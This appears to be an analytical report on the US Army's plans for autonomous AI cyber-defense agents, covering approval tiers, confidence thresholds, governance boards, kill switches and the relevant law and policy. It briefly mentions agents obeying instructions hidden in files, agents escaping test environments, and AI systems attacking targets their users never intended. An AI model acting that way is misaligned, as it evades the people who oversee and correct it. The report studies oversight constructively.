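| Temporary firewall block at one base | Yes, it expires by itself | Usually few | A website or service is unavailable for a while | None beforehand; an analyst reviews the ticket |
| Traffic block across the Army's network | Yes, once someone notices the mistake | Possibly thousands | Many bases lose a service they share | An analyst's approval, unless records show that almost nobody uses the address |
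| Isolating an office laptop | Yes, with one command | One | One person loses email and shared files | None at high confidence; an analyst's approval below that |
| Isolating a command server | Yes, but not the interrupted work | Possibly hundreds | A headquarters loses software it needs for an operation | Approval from someone responsible for the operation |
| Patching an office laptop | Usually, but removing the patch reopens the weakness | One | The laptop restarts at a bad moment or stops working | None for each laptop, after a person approves the patch |
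| Patching a command server | Sometimes only by restoring a backup | Possibly hundreds | The command software fails to start | Approval from someone responsible for the operation, after a test |

The number of users affected and the importance of their work are better guides than reversibility to which actions in the table need a person's approval. Nearly all of the actions are technically reversible, and the Army has asked for an "undo" function, but reconnecting a server doesn't make up for the hour a headquarters lost without it.

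The third row is the most disputable. There are good reasons to isolate a single laptop automatically, since this affects one person, an analyst can reverse it quickly, and a delay may let an intruder reach other machines. These reasons are weaker when IRON isolates many laptops. If it wrongly isolated 400 at the same headquarters, one after another, each decision would fall within the least restricted class, but together they would shut the headquarters down.

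One remedy is to limit how many laptops IRON can isolate without approval, perhaps to five an hour at one base. An intruder who spread quickly through 50 laptops would benefit from that limit, so the sixth case should alert an analyst immediately instead of joining the ordinary queue. The analyst would then decide whether the base had a serious intrusion or IRON had made the same mistake five times. This uses the analyst's time better than approving each laptop separately, because the pattern across alerts contains information that no single alert does.

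The Army could also withhold some commands from IRON entirely. Defender's "live response" is an obvious candidate because its effects depend on what the agent chooses to run. Lowering a threshold would not enable a command that IRON lacks permission to use.

### The same patch on a laptop and a server

In patching, the target can matter more than the action. In a hypothetical case, a software maker releases an update for a weakness that intruders are already exploiting. The weakness exists on 30,000 Army laptops and on a server at a division headquarters that runs the map showing commanders where their units are.

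IRON could install the update on a laptop and restart it over lunch. If the update failed, the owner would borrow another laptop. Asking an analyst to approve each installation would be impractical, since 30,000 approvals at one minute each would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. An analyst would more likely test the update on a few machines and then approve it once for all the laptops. IRON would choose the order and time of the restarts.

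Eubank's comments in April suggest that he sees patching as work people can't keep up with. He said AI tools now find weaknesses so quickly that telling somebody to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic", Breaking Defense reports. The argument is strong for large numbers of similar laptops, where volume causes the delay.

Restarting the server would cut off everyone using the map. During an operation, ten minutes without it might be more dangerous than the weakness. The update might also conflict with military software that has not yet been tested with it. A confidence threshold gives little protection here, because IRON can establish with near certainty that the server lacks the update without establishing whether the headquarters can spare the server at that moment. An operations officer, rather than a cyber analyst, would probably know that.

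That officer need not approve every step of the update. IRON could first update a backup server and check that the map still runs. It could also block outside connections to the vulnerable program, if nobody at the headquarters needs them. Only the switch to the updated server would clearly need the officer's approval, and the officer would choose when to make it.

Circumstances can also change which machine is more sensitive. On a quiet night between exercises, IRON might restart the server without disturbing anyone, while restarting a laptop like the captain's could interrupt urgent work. A rule that put every patch in the same tier, or every server in a stricter tier than every laptop, would not fit these cases. The Army has not said whether the tiers depend on the target, or whether IRON would have an up-to-date record of how important each computer is.

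## What does the Army mean when it says humans are responsible for risk?

An officer who approves a server restart makes the decision and takes responsibility for the result. With AI agents, a person may be responsible for an action that software chose. The Army's clearest public statement on the subject establishes who is responsible but not who decides.

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank said during a panel at TechNet Augusta on August 19, 2026, that "right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk." He added, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He also said he and his staff meet every day to set guardrails for their agents, and ask whether each risk is one for a human or one an agent could "answer".

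DefenseScoop and AFCEA quote both sentences as remarks about Task Force Lexington's agents. Neither reports that he mentioned Griffin. The Army released Griffin's call for solutions the next day.

### How Task Force Lexington trains an agent

ARCYBER formed the task force in April 2026, after some of its members visited technology experts on the West Coast and came back convinced that the command needed a small group with no other job. In August, Eubank said the group had 8 to 10 civilians and service members, led by a lieutenant colonel about to become a colonel. The group had taken about 45 days to create and train agents that copied human workflows.

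Each agent has a work role, the military's term for a defined cyber job. The early roles included developer, data engineer, host analyst (who looks for signs of intrusion on individual computers) and exploitation analyst (who studies how to get into a system). Other agents play the attacker in exercises. By August the command also had 17 "agentic mission elements" that search the military network every day. A mission element is normally a small group within a larger cyber team, so each of the 17 is probably a group of agents. ARCYBER hasn't said how many agents they contain.

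An agent starts with a job qualification record, which for a human trainee is usually a checklist of skills that a supervisor signs off. After training, it goes on a mission "with a human watching". When it makes a mistake, people teach it the right method and, in Eubank's words, "it goes back in and retrains itself." According to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, the qualification is an approval that an agent must receive before its first mission, and staff review its output before giving it the next assignment.

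The checks continue after an agent moves from the sandbox to the Army's live network. According to Lawrence, a human operator reviews the agent's work and retrains it before the operator and agent move on to another task. By October the task force had "mapped out" a complete cyber protection team of agents, with roles including network analyst and analytic support.

Eubank says the agents train "to the same standard that humans get trained". ARCYBER does not set the standard for humans by itself. U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Agreements streamline work role qualifications for Army cyber warriors* (2025) describes an admiral from U.S. Cyber Command, the headquarters for all the services' cyber forces, signing a memorandum that accepts an Army course as sufficient training for host and network analysts. Without it, the Army's cyber warrant officers needed further courses to be certified. ARCYBER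 has not said whether anyone outside the command certifies its agents in the same roles.

A human standard also leaves out some failures that are common in AI models and rare in people. An agent might obey an instruction hidden in the text of a suspicious file, and retraining it to fix one error can change its behavior on other tasks. An agent should therefore qualify again after retraining, at least on the tasks where a mistake would matter. ARCYBER may already require this, but no public account mentions it.

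Eubank said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", and credited the command's "tight framework". The claim is plausible, since agents with few permissions have few ways to stray, but it is less informative about how they would behave with more. He did not say what counts as straying, how many missions the agents had completed or how often they had needed correction.

### Doing a task, deciding to act and accepting the risk

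Suppose an agent searching the network for stolen accounts finds that an account at a supply depot is opening hundreds of files it has never opened before. Disabling the account goes beyond the task of finding it and requires a decision, because the user might be an intruder or a clerk preparing an urgent shipment. Somebody also has to accept the risk that the decision is wrong, which means agreeing beforehand to proceed despite a known chance of harm.

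The table shows four ways to divide these between people and the agent. The last column shows where responsibility would normally fall in a military unit, not a published ARCYBER rule.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | Who decides to disable the account | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | Finds the account and reports it | An analyst | The officer in charge of the search |
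| Approval for each action | Prepares the command and waits | An analyst | The officer who gave the analyst that authority |
| Automatic action within limits | Disables the account if the case meets the limits | The agent | The officer who approved the limits |
| Open-ended authority | Weighs the possible harm and acts as it sees fit | The agent | Nobody, for that kind of action |

Eubank's statement rules out open-ended authority and fits the first two arrangements. It can be read to either allow or forbid automatic action within limits, because there the agent decides while an officer remains responsible.

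Eubank's phrase "humans are all responsible" could mean that people currently make every risky decision, or that they are accountable for the outcomes. His question about whether an agent could "answer" a risk supports the first reading. He must mean that the agent would make the decision, since an agent cannot be responsible in the military sense when nobody can relieve it of command or court-martial it. But "responsible" more often has the second meaning, and commanders are already accountable for decisions their subordinates make without asking. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who sat on the same panel, listed "human accountability" among the purposes of the Army's AI work, which is closer to the second reading.

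An agent also makes decisions when it searches. If it examines 10,000 computers and reports three, it has in effect cleared the other 9,997, and no analyst will recheck them all. An intruder on one of the cleared machines may stay for months. A person can accept that risk only if somebody has measured how often the agent misses an intruder, for example by planting harmless traces of an attack and counting how many the agent finds. An officer who has not seen that figure is responsible for the search but does not know how large the risk is.

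### How the position has moved

In August 2025, a year before the Griffin call, Pugh thought software could save soldiers time by detecting malicious code, but that it was important to keep a human in the loop (Breaking Defense, 2025). He called AI "a huge supplement for an individual" and said this was more his own view than the Army's.

The April 2026 exercise raised the possibility of agents acting with less supervision. Afterwards, according to Breaking Defense, Eubank asked reporters, "Where does AI have autonomy to do things in the cyberspace defense environment?" He said the most important lesson for ARCYBER was that it had to determine "risk acceptance" for agents. He wanted a "risk acceptance continuum" from his team, which suggests a scale from actions a person must always approve to actions an agent may take alone, though he did not define the term. The U.S. Army account of the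 exercise doesn't mention the continuum, but it reports that Eubank left with 19 items to work on, none of them a product.

Pugh's suggestion that the Army might accept more risk in wartime would move agents toward the freer end of such a scale. Four months later Eubank placed all of ARCYBER's agents at the cautious end. This did not necessarily reverse his April remarks, which were about what the command might allow one day rather than what it allowed at the time. In October he said the command writes its guardrails from what human operators have learned about running, defending and attacking networks, and then loosens them step by step. He compared the agents to human operators who "are basic", probably a reference to the lowest proficiency level in military cyber jobs, and said they were "only allowed to do so much", but that as they learn, "we open the framework up."

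Pugh in April and Eubank in October gave different reasons for loosening control. In Eubank's account, agents get more freedom by performing well under observation. In Pugh's, they would get it in wartime because the Army needs speed, whether or not their record has improved. The two reasons could conflict badly, because an agent's good record could be least reliable when the Army has the strongest reason to trust it. For example, an agent might spend a year of peacetime missions learning to recognize familiar intrusions, then face an enemy who has saved new methods for the first day of a war.

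A sensible continuum would separate an agent's record from the urgency of the situation. The record could determine the most freedom the agent may ever have, and the urgency could determine how much of that freedom it uses on a given day. The start of a war would then not allow an agent that had only isolated laptops under supervision to disconnect servers. ARCYBER hasn't published a continuum, so it is unclear whether its staff finished one.

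### How the command adjusts oversight

Ceder's October 19 report has the most detail on how an agent gains freedom to act. Eubank said that staff inside the headquarters watch agents learn and "determine what we should let them do on their own", and that this process was "occurring daily and weekly".

He said all work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" for the time being. But the article's main example of the safeguard is that every team of agents checked in with its human team each day and did not operate alone. A daily check-in is much looser than approval for each action, since an agent working around the clock could take thousands of steps between reports. This is reasonable if the steps are searches, and the agent might wait for approval before changing anything on the network. If the steps include changes, the arrangement is closer to a human on the loop who checks only once a day.

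Taken literally, the October wording is stricter than Eubank's August wording, because it no longer includes work that agents do while people only watch. Eubank is probably using the phrases loosely, since he also spoke of giving agents more freedom in the same October appearance. A less likely explanation is that ARCYBER tightened its rules after AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped their test environments.

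The article's description of the governance board is also ambiguous. The board decides whether an agent may "continue performing a task without human intervention" or may "work unsupervised". "Continue" implies that some agents already perform tasks without intervention before the board considers them, presumably while someone watches. "Unsupervised" would then mean that nobody watches. This reading is tentative because it rests on one sentence of a reporter's paraphrase, but the distinction matters. A supervisor who never intervenes still learns how the agent behaves, and without one an agent might repeat an error for weeks.

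Ceder doesn't report who sits on the board, what evidence it requires or whether it has approved any agent. It's also unclear whether the board can reduce an agent's freedom after granting it. Eubank's public remarks are about opening the framework up, and he hasn't described a case in which the command restricted an agent after a mistake. Retraining corrects the agent, but restricting it as well is safer until somebody has tested the correction.

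The board's authority may also have a practical limit. Lawrence reports that the task force shares the tools it has built with other military cyber organizations, including the Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command. If another command runs a Lexington tool on its own network, an ARCYBER board has no obvious power over how closely the tool is supervised. The receiving command would have to accept the risk itself, preferably after seeing the agent's record of mistakes.

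### What would count as breaking the claim

Eubank's statement describes how things stood in August. He said "right now, today" on a conference panel and did not promise that it would remain true. ARCYBER could later give an agent more authority without contradicting him. In the meantime, the statement still commits the command to something, and how much depends on what "responsible" means.

If the Army means that people make every risky decision, a single case of an agent disabling an account without approval would disprove the claim, even if the account belonged to an intruder. ARCYBER could support the claim by publishing how many changes its agents made to the network and how many of those a person had approved.

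If the Army means only that someone is accountable afterwards, its claim that humans are responsible for risk gives the public little assurance, because it would be true almost regardless of what the agents did. A commander is accountable for everything a unit does, including what its software does, so the claim would remain true even if agents disconnected half the Army's computers overnight. It would also have been true of the automatic antivirus tools the Army has used for years.

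The most useful version is in between. It would require a named person with the authority to approve a kind of action to consider what could go wrong and agree to it before an agent takes it. An agent's ordinary mistakes would not break this commitment, because the person had accepted that some would happen. The Army would break it if an agent acted outside the limits anyone had approved, as in the incidents the AI companies disclosed. The Army would also break it if an investigation after an accident found no record of who allowed the action, or found that the person who approved it had no idea how the agent behaved.

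The red-team agents, which play attackers, would be a good case to check because an attacker's methods can crash a working computer, even in an exercise. A red-team agent on the live network would carry more risk than an agent that only searches, so someone should have decided which machines it may attack and what it must leave alone. The Army has not said whether these agents operate outside the sandbox.

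The claim would be harder to sustain for ECHOTRIBBLE, the command's planned offensive program. Eubank's August remarks covered attacking networks as well as defending them. In documents Biddle obtained, ARCYBER tells potential contractors that the agents should find their own way through an adversary's systems and that "neutralizing" a target might mean temporarily disabling a threat or deleting it. The program is still in development, so it does not contradict what Eubank said about existing agents. But an officer who launches such an agent may not know which systems it will reach, and would have to accept a risk nobody can describe in advance. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked targets their users never intended.

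### Whether the claim can carry over to IRON

The day after Eubank's panel, Pugh said in an interview with Breaking Defense that Griffin's agents would respond to threats autonomously (*Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*, 2026). He and Eubank could both be right, because Lexington's agents existed and IRON did not.

Read strictly, Eubank's claim means that people make every risky decision. That cannot be true of IRON as the Army described it in the call, because isolating a computer is a risky decision and the Army asked for it to happen automatically once a case meets the thresholds.

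The version that requires a named person to accept each kind of risk beforehand could apply to IRON, and thresholds would help. Suppose tests show that one in 50 of IRON's isolations at a given threshold is a mistake, and that IRON would isolate about 100 laptops a week. An officer who approves that threshold accepts about two wrongly disconnected laptops a week, and can weigh that number against the harm from slower responses. If the true number is 20 a week, the officer's acceptance no longer covers what IRON is doing, and the command should suspend automatic isolation until someone has decided whether to accept the higher risk. This works only if the test conditions resemble the real network and someone keeps counting mistakes after IRON goes live.

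Lexington's method of building trust would be harder to transfer to IRON. Its staff train an agent for one role, watch it and correct it, so they have seen many of its mistakes before it reaches the live network. IRON will come from two companies, in a pilot that may last no more than 90 days. Eubank also said his command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of token costs and partly because of concerns about AI governance. ARCYBER can therefore probably decide when most of its agents change. Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology haven't said which models IRON will use, but if they choose commercial ones, an outside company could change a model after the officer has accepted its error rate.

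Task Force Secure could still borrow much of the procedure. It could run IRON in a sandbox on recorded attacks, then let it recommend actions on the live network while analysts decide, and allow automatic isolation only after comparing IRON's recommendations with the analysts' decisions. An analyst who disagreed with IRON would be giving it the same kind of correction that Lexington's staff give their agents. The pilot is long enough to begin this process for office laptops, but probably too short for many real intrusions to occur.

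Someone also has to decide which officer accepts the risk. The lieutenant colonel who runs Task Force Secure is close enough to the system to understand its mistakes, but may lack the authority to accept a risk to another unit's operation. Eubank has more authority but less time to study individual thresholds. Pugh is only an adviser, but he told Breaking Defense that he wants monthly progress reports on each of the three projects, with everyone who can remove an obstacle in the same room. One of those meetings would be a good place to decide who accepts IRON's risk, ideally before the first automatic isolation.

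## What do law and military policy require of a human decision?

No public law or Pentagon-wide policy appears to require a person to approve each defensive action on the Army's own network. The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy covers weapons and excludes cyberspace. Other rules require an official to accept the risk of running a system and the military to be able to correct it, but they don't require approval before each action. The military runs its networks partly through unpublished orders, which could contain such a requirement. AFCEA does not report which policy and legal questions Pugh meant when he spoke about Griffin in August.

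### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.)

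IRON falls outside the directive for two reasons. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that disconnects Army laptops to protect them is hard to describe as a weapon, so removing the cyberspace exclusion would probably not bring IRON under the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the same exemption for cyber weapons in the directive's 2012 version.

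On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. As of early December, no reliable public report shows that the department has updated it. The memorandum does not call for the update to cover cyberspace.

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require an operator to approve every shot. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the phrase has no agreed definition, and in 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations described it as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, including how much time there is to act and how the weapon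 might fail.

A commander can therefore exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. For example, a commander might switch on a system that shoots down incoming rockets, restrict it to the airspace over one base, and let it fire without further approval. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive waives this review for supervised systems that defend a staffed base against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as they target objects and not people.

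The Army makes much the same argument for Griffin. Even if the Army voluntarily applied the weapons standard to IRON, it could probably let IRON act under supervision. But the comparison with rocket defense is limited because IRON would disconnect the Army's own computers rather than fire at enemy projectiles, so its mistakes would affect the soldiers it is defending.

The directive treats a change of settings more strictly than anything known about Griffin does. According to Just Security, the Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that operators still decide whether to attack. Under the directive, a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode generally needs the senior review, whichever mode its operators plan to use. If a similar rule covered IRON, senior officials would have to review automatic isolation before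 anyone could enable it by lowering a threshold. They would also have to repeat the review after a substantial change to the algorithms, which would help if a company replaced the AI model.

### Authorizing the system and accepting its risk

Computer security rules apply to IRON more directly. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires agency heads to protect their systems in proportion to the harm a breach could cause, and to have procedures for detecting and responding to incidents. Congress did not specify whether a person or a program should carry out the response.

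The Pentagon has carried out this duty mainly through its Risk Management Framework, described in DoD Instruction 8510.01. Before a system goes live, staff judge how much harm its failure could cause, install security controls and test them. A senior official, the authorizing official, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can grant an authority to operate, grant it with conditions, allow only a time-limited test, or refuse. In September 2025 the department announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

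This process requires a human to authorize IRON as a whole, but not to approve individual actions such as isolating the captain's laptop. The authorizing official could require approval for some actions as a condition of authorization, for example by allowing IRON to isolate office laptops automatically but requiring an analyst's agreement for servers. An administrator could not then properly remove the analyst by changing a threshold, because the change would break the terms of the authorization. For a short pilot, the natural choice would be a time-limited permission to test, which would give the official a fixed date to reconsider.

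The Pentagon's leaders have made this safeguard easier to remove. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, created a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth listing "authority to operate" and testing among the barriers the department was "blowing up".

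The board cannot waive FISMA, but it could probably waive or shorten the authority-to-operate process, because that process comes from department policy. No public account connects the board with Griffin, but a company that finds the authorization too slow can now complain to the board.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing many old barriers but argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They note that the strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. If IRON had to keep that pace, Task Force Secure would have a month at most to measure a new model's mistakes before relying on it. Kane and Chaudhry expect such haste to defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust, and then work around, a model whose failures nobody has studied.

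### Responding to an incident

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2012 manual on cyber incident handling, defenders who find an intrusion should contain the damage, preserve evidence, keep records and report the incident to higher headquarters. The manual predates AI agents, and its procedures assume that people do most of this work.

Isolating a laptop would complete only the first of those tasks. If IRON then patched and restarted the laptop, the restart would erase its memory, where some malicious programs leave their only trace. To prevent this, the Army could have IRON copy the memory first or forbid it to restart any machine that analysts still need to examine. Either rule would protect the investigation without making IRON wait for approval before it isolates the laptop.

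Local procedures may be stricter. A headquarters might require the duty officer's consent before anyone disconnects a command server for any reason. If so, the Army would have to decide whether an officer who approved IRON's threshold in October has also consented to a disconnection in December. A cautious lawyer would probably say no, because the officer could not have known in October what the server would be doing when it was disconnected. The Army could settle this by rewriting the procedure before IRON goes live.

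### The AI principles and the 2026 memorandum

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, which must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). Governability, which matters most for IRON, requires the Pentagon to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

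A governable system needs an off switch, which is different from an approval step. The kill switch the Army reportedly wants would stop pending actions at higher tiers, but administrators would also need a way to shut down IRON itself, since a fault might affect its ordinary actions too. The "responsible" principle requires personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. Eubank's statement that humans are responsible for risk is similar, and neither makes clear who makes each decision.

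How much weight the principles still have is uncertain. The 2023 directive applies them to autonomous weapons, but IRON is not one, so for Griffin they rest on the 2020 decision. The announcement of that decision is still on the renamed department's website, but this is weak evidence that the principles remain in force. The January strategy has a different emphasis, summed up in the title of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Leaving ethics out of the strategy does not repeal the principles, but it gives a program manager less reason to delay a purchase over them.

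Trump's June memorandum is a firmer basis for controls on IRON because it comes from the current president and covers all AI that national security agencies adopt. It requires that AI to be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". IRON would meet that definition if an analyst watched it and could reconnect a laptop it had isolated. It would also meet the definition if an analyst approved every isolation, but the memorandum does not require that approval.

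The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Amazon Web Services could not, for example, replace IRON's model and tell the Army afterwards. This partly addresses the risk that an officer might accept one model's error rate and then be given a different model. The protection depends on what counts as a material change and whether the Army tests the new model before approving it.

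The memorandum also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but the duties in that passage concern only free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. They could matter to Griffin, since an agent that looks for stolen accounts has to examine what soldiers do online, but they do not cover a wrongly disconnected server. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the memorandum more broadly, as making the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. That reading fits the rest of the text, which creates no outside regulator.

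Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, the work of showing that an AI system is reliable and lawful, and directs no money to it. The memorandum does assign some of that work by giving the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But their objection still has force, because a testing method is of little use until some office has the staff to apply it to systems like IRON.

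The most likely place for a specific rule about agents is another policy that the memorandum ordered, on the governance of AI in national security systems. These include systems critical to military missions, and much of the Army's network probably qualifies. The Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for such systems, had until September 3 to issue the policy. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never become public.

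### What Congress has required

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. No comparable provision for defending the military's own computers is publicly known.

Congress's work on military AI for fiscal 2026 dealt mostly with organization. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions of that year's bill told the Pentagon to develop governance frameworks and set up teams to oversee AI models. The Institute for Law & AI lists a more relevant task for the Pentagon, a strategy for advanced AI with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". Such a strategy could eventually lead to a rule requiring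 human approval, but the Pentagon would decide what is appropriate.

Another provision requires the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver of Directive 3000.09, according to the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces. Congress would learn nothing about Griffin from these notices, because the directive excludes Griffin and the Army therefore doesn't need a waiver.

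### Inside and outside the Army's network

The Army has broad authority over computers it owns. When users log in, they see a notice that the government monitors the system, and they consent by continuing. If IRON disconnects a laptop, it interrupts work on government property, and the resulting dispute is mostly between parts of the Army.

US joint doctrine (Joint Publication 3-12) separates "internal defensive measures", taken within the defended network, from "response actions", taken outside it without the permission of the affected system's owner. Response actions need a properly coordinated military order because they can amount to a use of force against another country.

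Suppose IRON finds that an intruder has hacked a foreign hospital's server and is using it to control an Army laptop. IRON can block traffic between the two machines from the Army's side. The hospital's server keeps running, and the hospital may never learn of the block. If IRON instead entered the server and deleted the intruder's program, the United States would have altered a civilian computer in another country, and the deletion might stop software that the hospital needs. Lawyers would ask whether the action violated the other country's sovereignty, who had ordered it, and whether the president or the defense secretary had to approve it.

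The publicly known functions of IRON all fall on the internal side of this line. Any deception agents the Army adds would need a rule for decoy files that leave the network. A decoy that keeps an intruder busy on an Army server stays inside the network, but one that reports its location after the intruder copies it out of the network runs on somebody else's computer, even though the intruder put it there.

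ECHOTRIBBLE, ARCYBER's separate program, is designed for offense. In a document that Biddle obtained, the command describes agents capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The wording does not specify whether a person would choose an enemy server and send the agent to disable it, or the agent would search a network and choose the server itself. For a missile, that difference would separate a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one and could determine whether it needed the senior review. ECHOTRIBBLE does not need the review in either case, because the directive's exclusion covers cyber attack as well as cyber defense.

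In an armed conflict, the law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, and the people who launch an agent are still bound by that rule when they let software choose the target. Congress requires the defense secretary to notify its defense committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations against foreign targets. The notice usually comes after the operation, so Congress can question the decision but not make it.

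Krueger, the program's critic, also told Biddle that AI systems had "proven willing to kill" in simulations to achieve their goals. Simulations are weak evidence of how a particular military agent would behave, but his warning about unintended targets rests on real incidents. Hitting the wrong target in defense would usually damage the Army's own work, while in an attack it could damage a hospital in a country outside the conflict. The Army has no undo function for computers that belong to others.

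### Which limits commanders can change

The limits on Griffin come from several levels of authority. The table shows the main limits and who could loosen them. The last two rows are partly inferred because the Army has not published IRON's authorization or its operating orders.

| Limit on IRON | Where it comes from | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| The military must protect its network and have procedures for incidents | FISMA | Congress |
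| IRON may not act in other people's systems without legal authority | US and international law | No Army commander alone |
| People must be able to monitor and correct the system | The June 2026 presidential memorandum | The president |
| People must be able to disengage or deactivate the system | The 2020 AI principles | The Secretary of War |
| An official must accept the system's risk before it operates | Department policy that implements FISMA | Department leaders, or the Barrier Removal Board by waiver |
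| An analyst must approve certain actions | Any condition in the authorization, or an Army order | The authorizing official, or the commander who gave the order |
| IRON must reach a given confidence before it acts | Settings in the software | Administrators, within any limits set above them |

Only the first two rows are legal duties in the ordinary sense. The presidential memorandum binds the department, but nobody can enforce it in court, and a later president can replace it, as Trump replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject.

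Military law also lets a commander make an optional practice mandatory for subordinates. If Eubank ordered that no one may enable automatic isolation of servers without his consent, an administrator who did so anyway could be punished for disobeying a lawful order. The order would protect human approval better than a setting that anyone with the right password can change, but only while Eubank or his successor kept it in force.

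## How sure must an agent be before it acts alone?

A sensible number for each of IRON's confidence thresholds depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how much damage an intruder could do while a person decides. A short calculation gives a starting point.

### A rule for acting or waiting

Suppose IRON receives an alert that has a probability p of being a real attack. It can act at once or wait for an analyst. If it acts and the alert is false, the harm is C, such as an hour of interrupted work. If it waits and the attack is real, the harm is L, the damage the intruder does before the analyst responds. C and L must be measured in the same unit, which can be dollars, lost hours or anything else.

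Acting at once has an average cost of (1 − p) × C, because the Army pays C only when the alert is false. Waiting has an average cost of p × L. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p) × C is smaller than p × L, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

Two invented cases show how much the threshold can vary. Briefly blocking a laptop's traffic does little harm, so let C be 1 and L be 20. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. IRON should block the laptop even when the alert is probably false, because a real intruder would do 20 times as much damage as a mistaken block. Isolating a command server might interrupt an operation, so let C be 200 and L be 50. The threshold is then 200/250, or 80 percent.

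A reliable undo function lowers C, the harm done by a wrong isolation. If operators could reconnect the server quickly enough to cut C from 200 to 50, the threshold would fall from 80 to 50 percent. If the undo function failed one time in ten, C would average 65 and the threshold would be about 57 percent. A faster analyst raises the threshold by lowering L. If someone always answered within a minute, L might fall from 50 to 5, and with C at 200, IRON should then wait unless it was almost 98 percent sure. The best threshold for the same server could therefore be higher at noon than at 3 a.m., when analysts may take longer to answer.

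The rule assumes that the analyst is always right, that review takes no time and that immediate action prevents all the damage. In practice, analysts make mistakes and review takes up their time, both of which make waiting less valuable and lower the threshold. If the time spent reviewing the laptop alert counted as a loss of 1 unit, the same as a wrong block, asking an analyst would never be worthwhile. But if the intruder has already moved to another machine, isolating the first one achieves little, and the threshold should be higher.

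### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare compared with harmless events, so most of an agent's alarms can be false even if the agent is accurate. Suppose an agent examines 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. If it detects 99 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the harmless events, it catches 99 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 percent of its alarms are real.

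In the invented cases, a 9 percent chance that an alarm is real is enough to justify briefly blocking a laptop but far too low to justify isolating a command server. To reach 80 percent, the agent could raise no more than about 25 false alarms in the million, one-fortieth as many as before. Catching more attacks would barely help, since the agent already catches 99 of the 100.

IRON will examine alerts that other tools have already filtered, so a larger share should be real, though it is hard to say how much larger. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a multi-agent triage system, cites studies in which nearly 99 percent of alerts were false and industry reports of 40 to 45 percent. The Army has not published its own false-alert rate.

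That range greatly affects how to read a test result. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an incident response agent at Amazon Web Services, one of the two companies working on Griffin. The test used patterns from 129 past incidents to create 794 cases in test cloud environments, 475 with real attacks and 319 with harmless activity. The agent recognized 97.1 percent of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4 percent of the harmless cases. About 84 percent of its alarms were real, enough to pass the invented threshold for a server.

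But most of the cases in that test were attacks. If only one alert in 100 were an attack, the same error rates would give about 97 real alarms and 2,600 false ones for every 10,000 alerts. Fewer than 4 percent of the alarms would be real, too few to justify even the laptop block. Amazon Web Services has not said whether IRON will use this agent.

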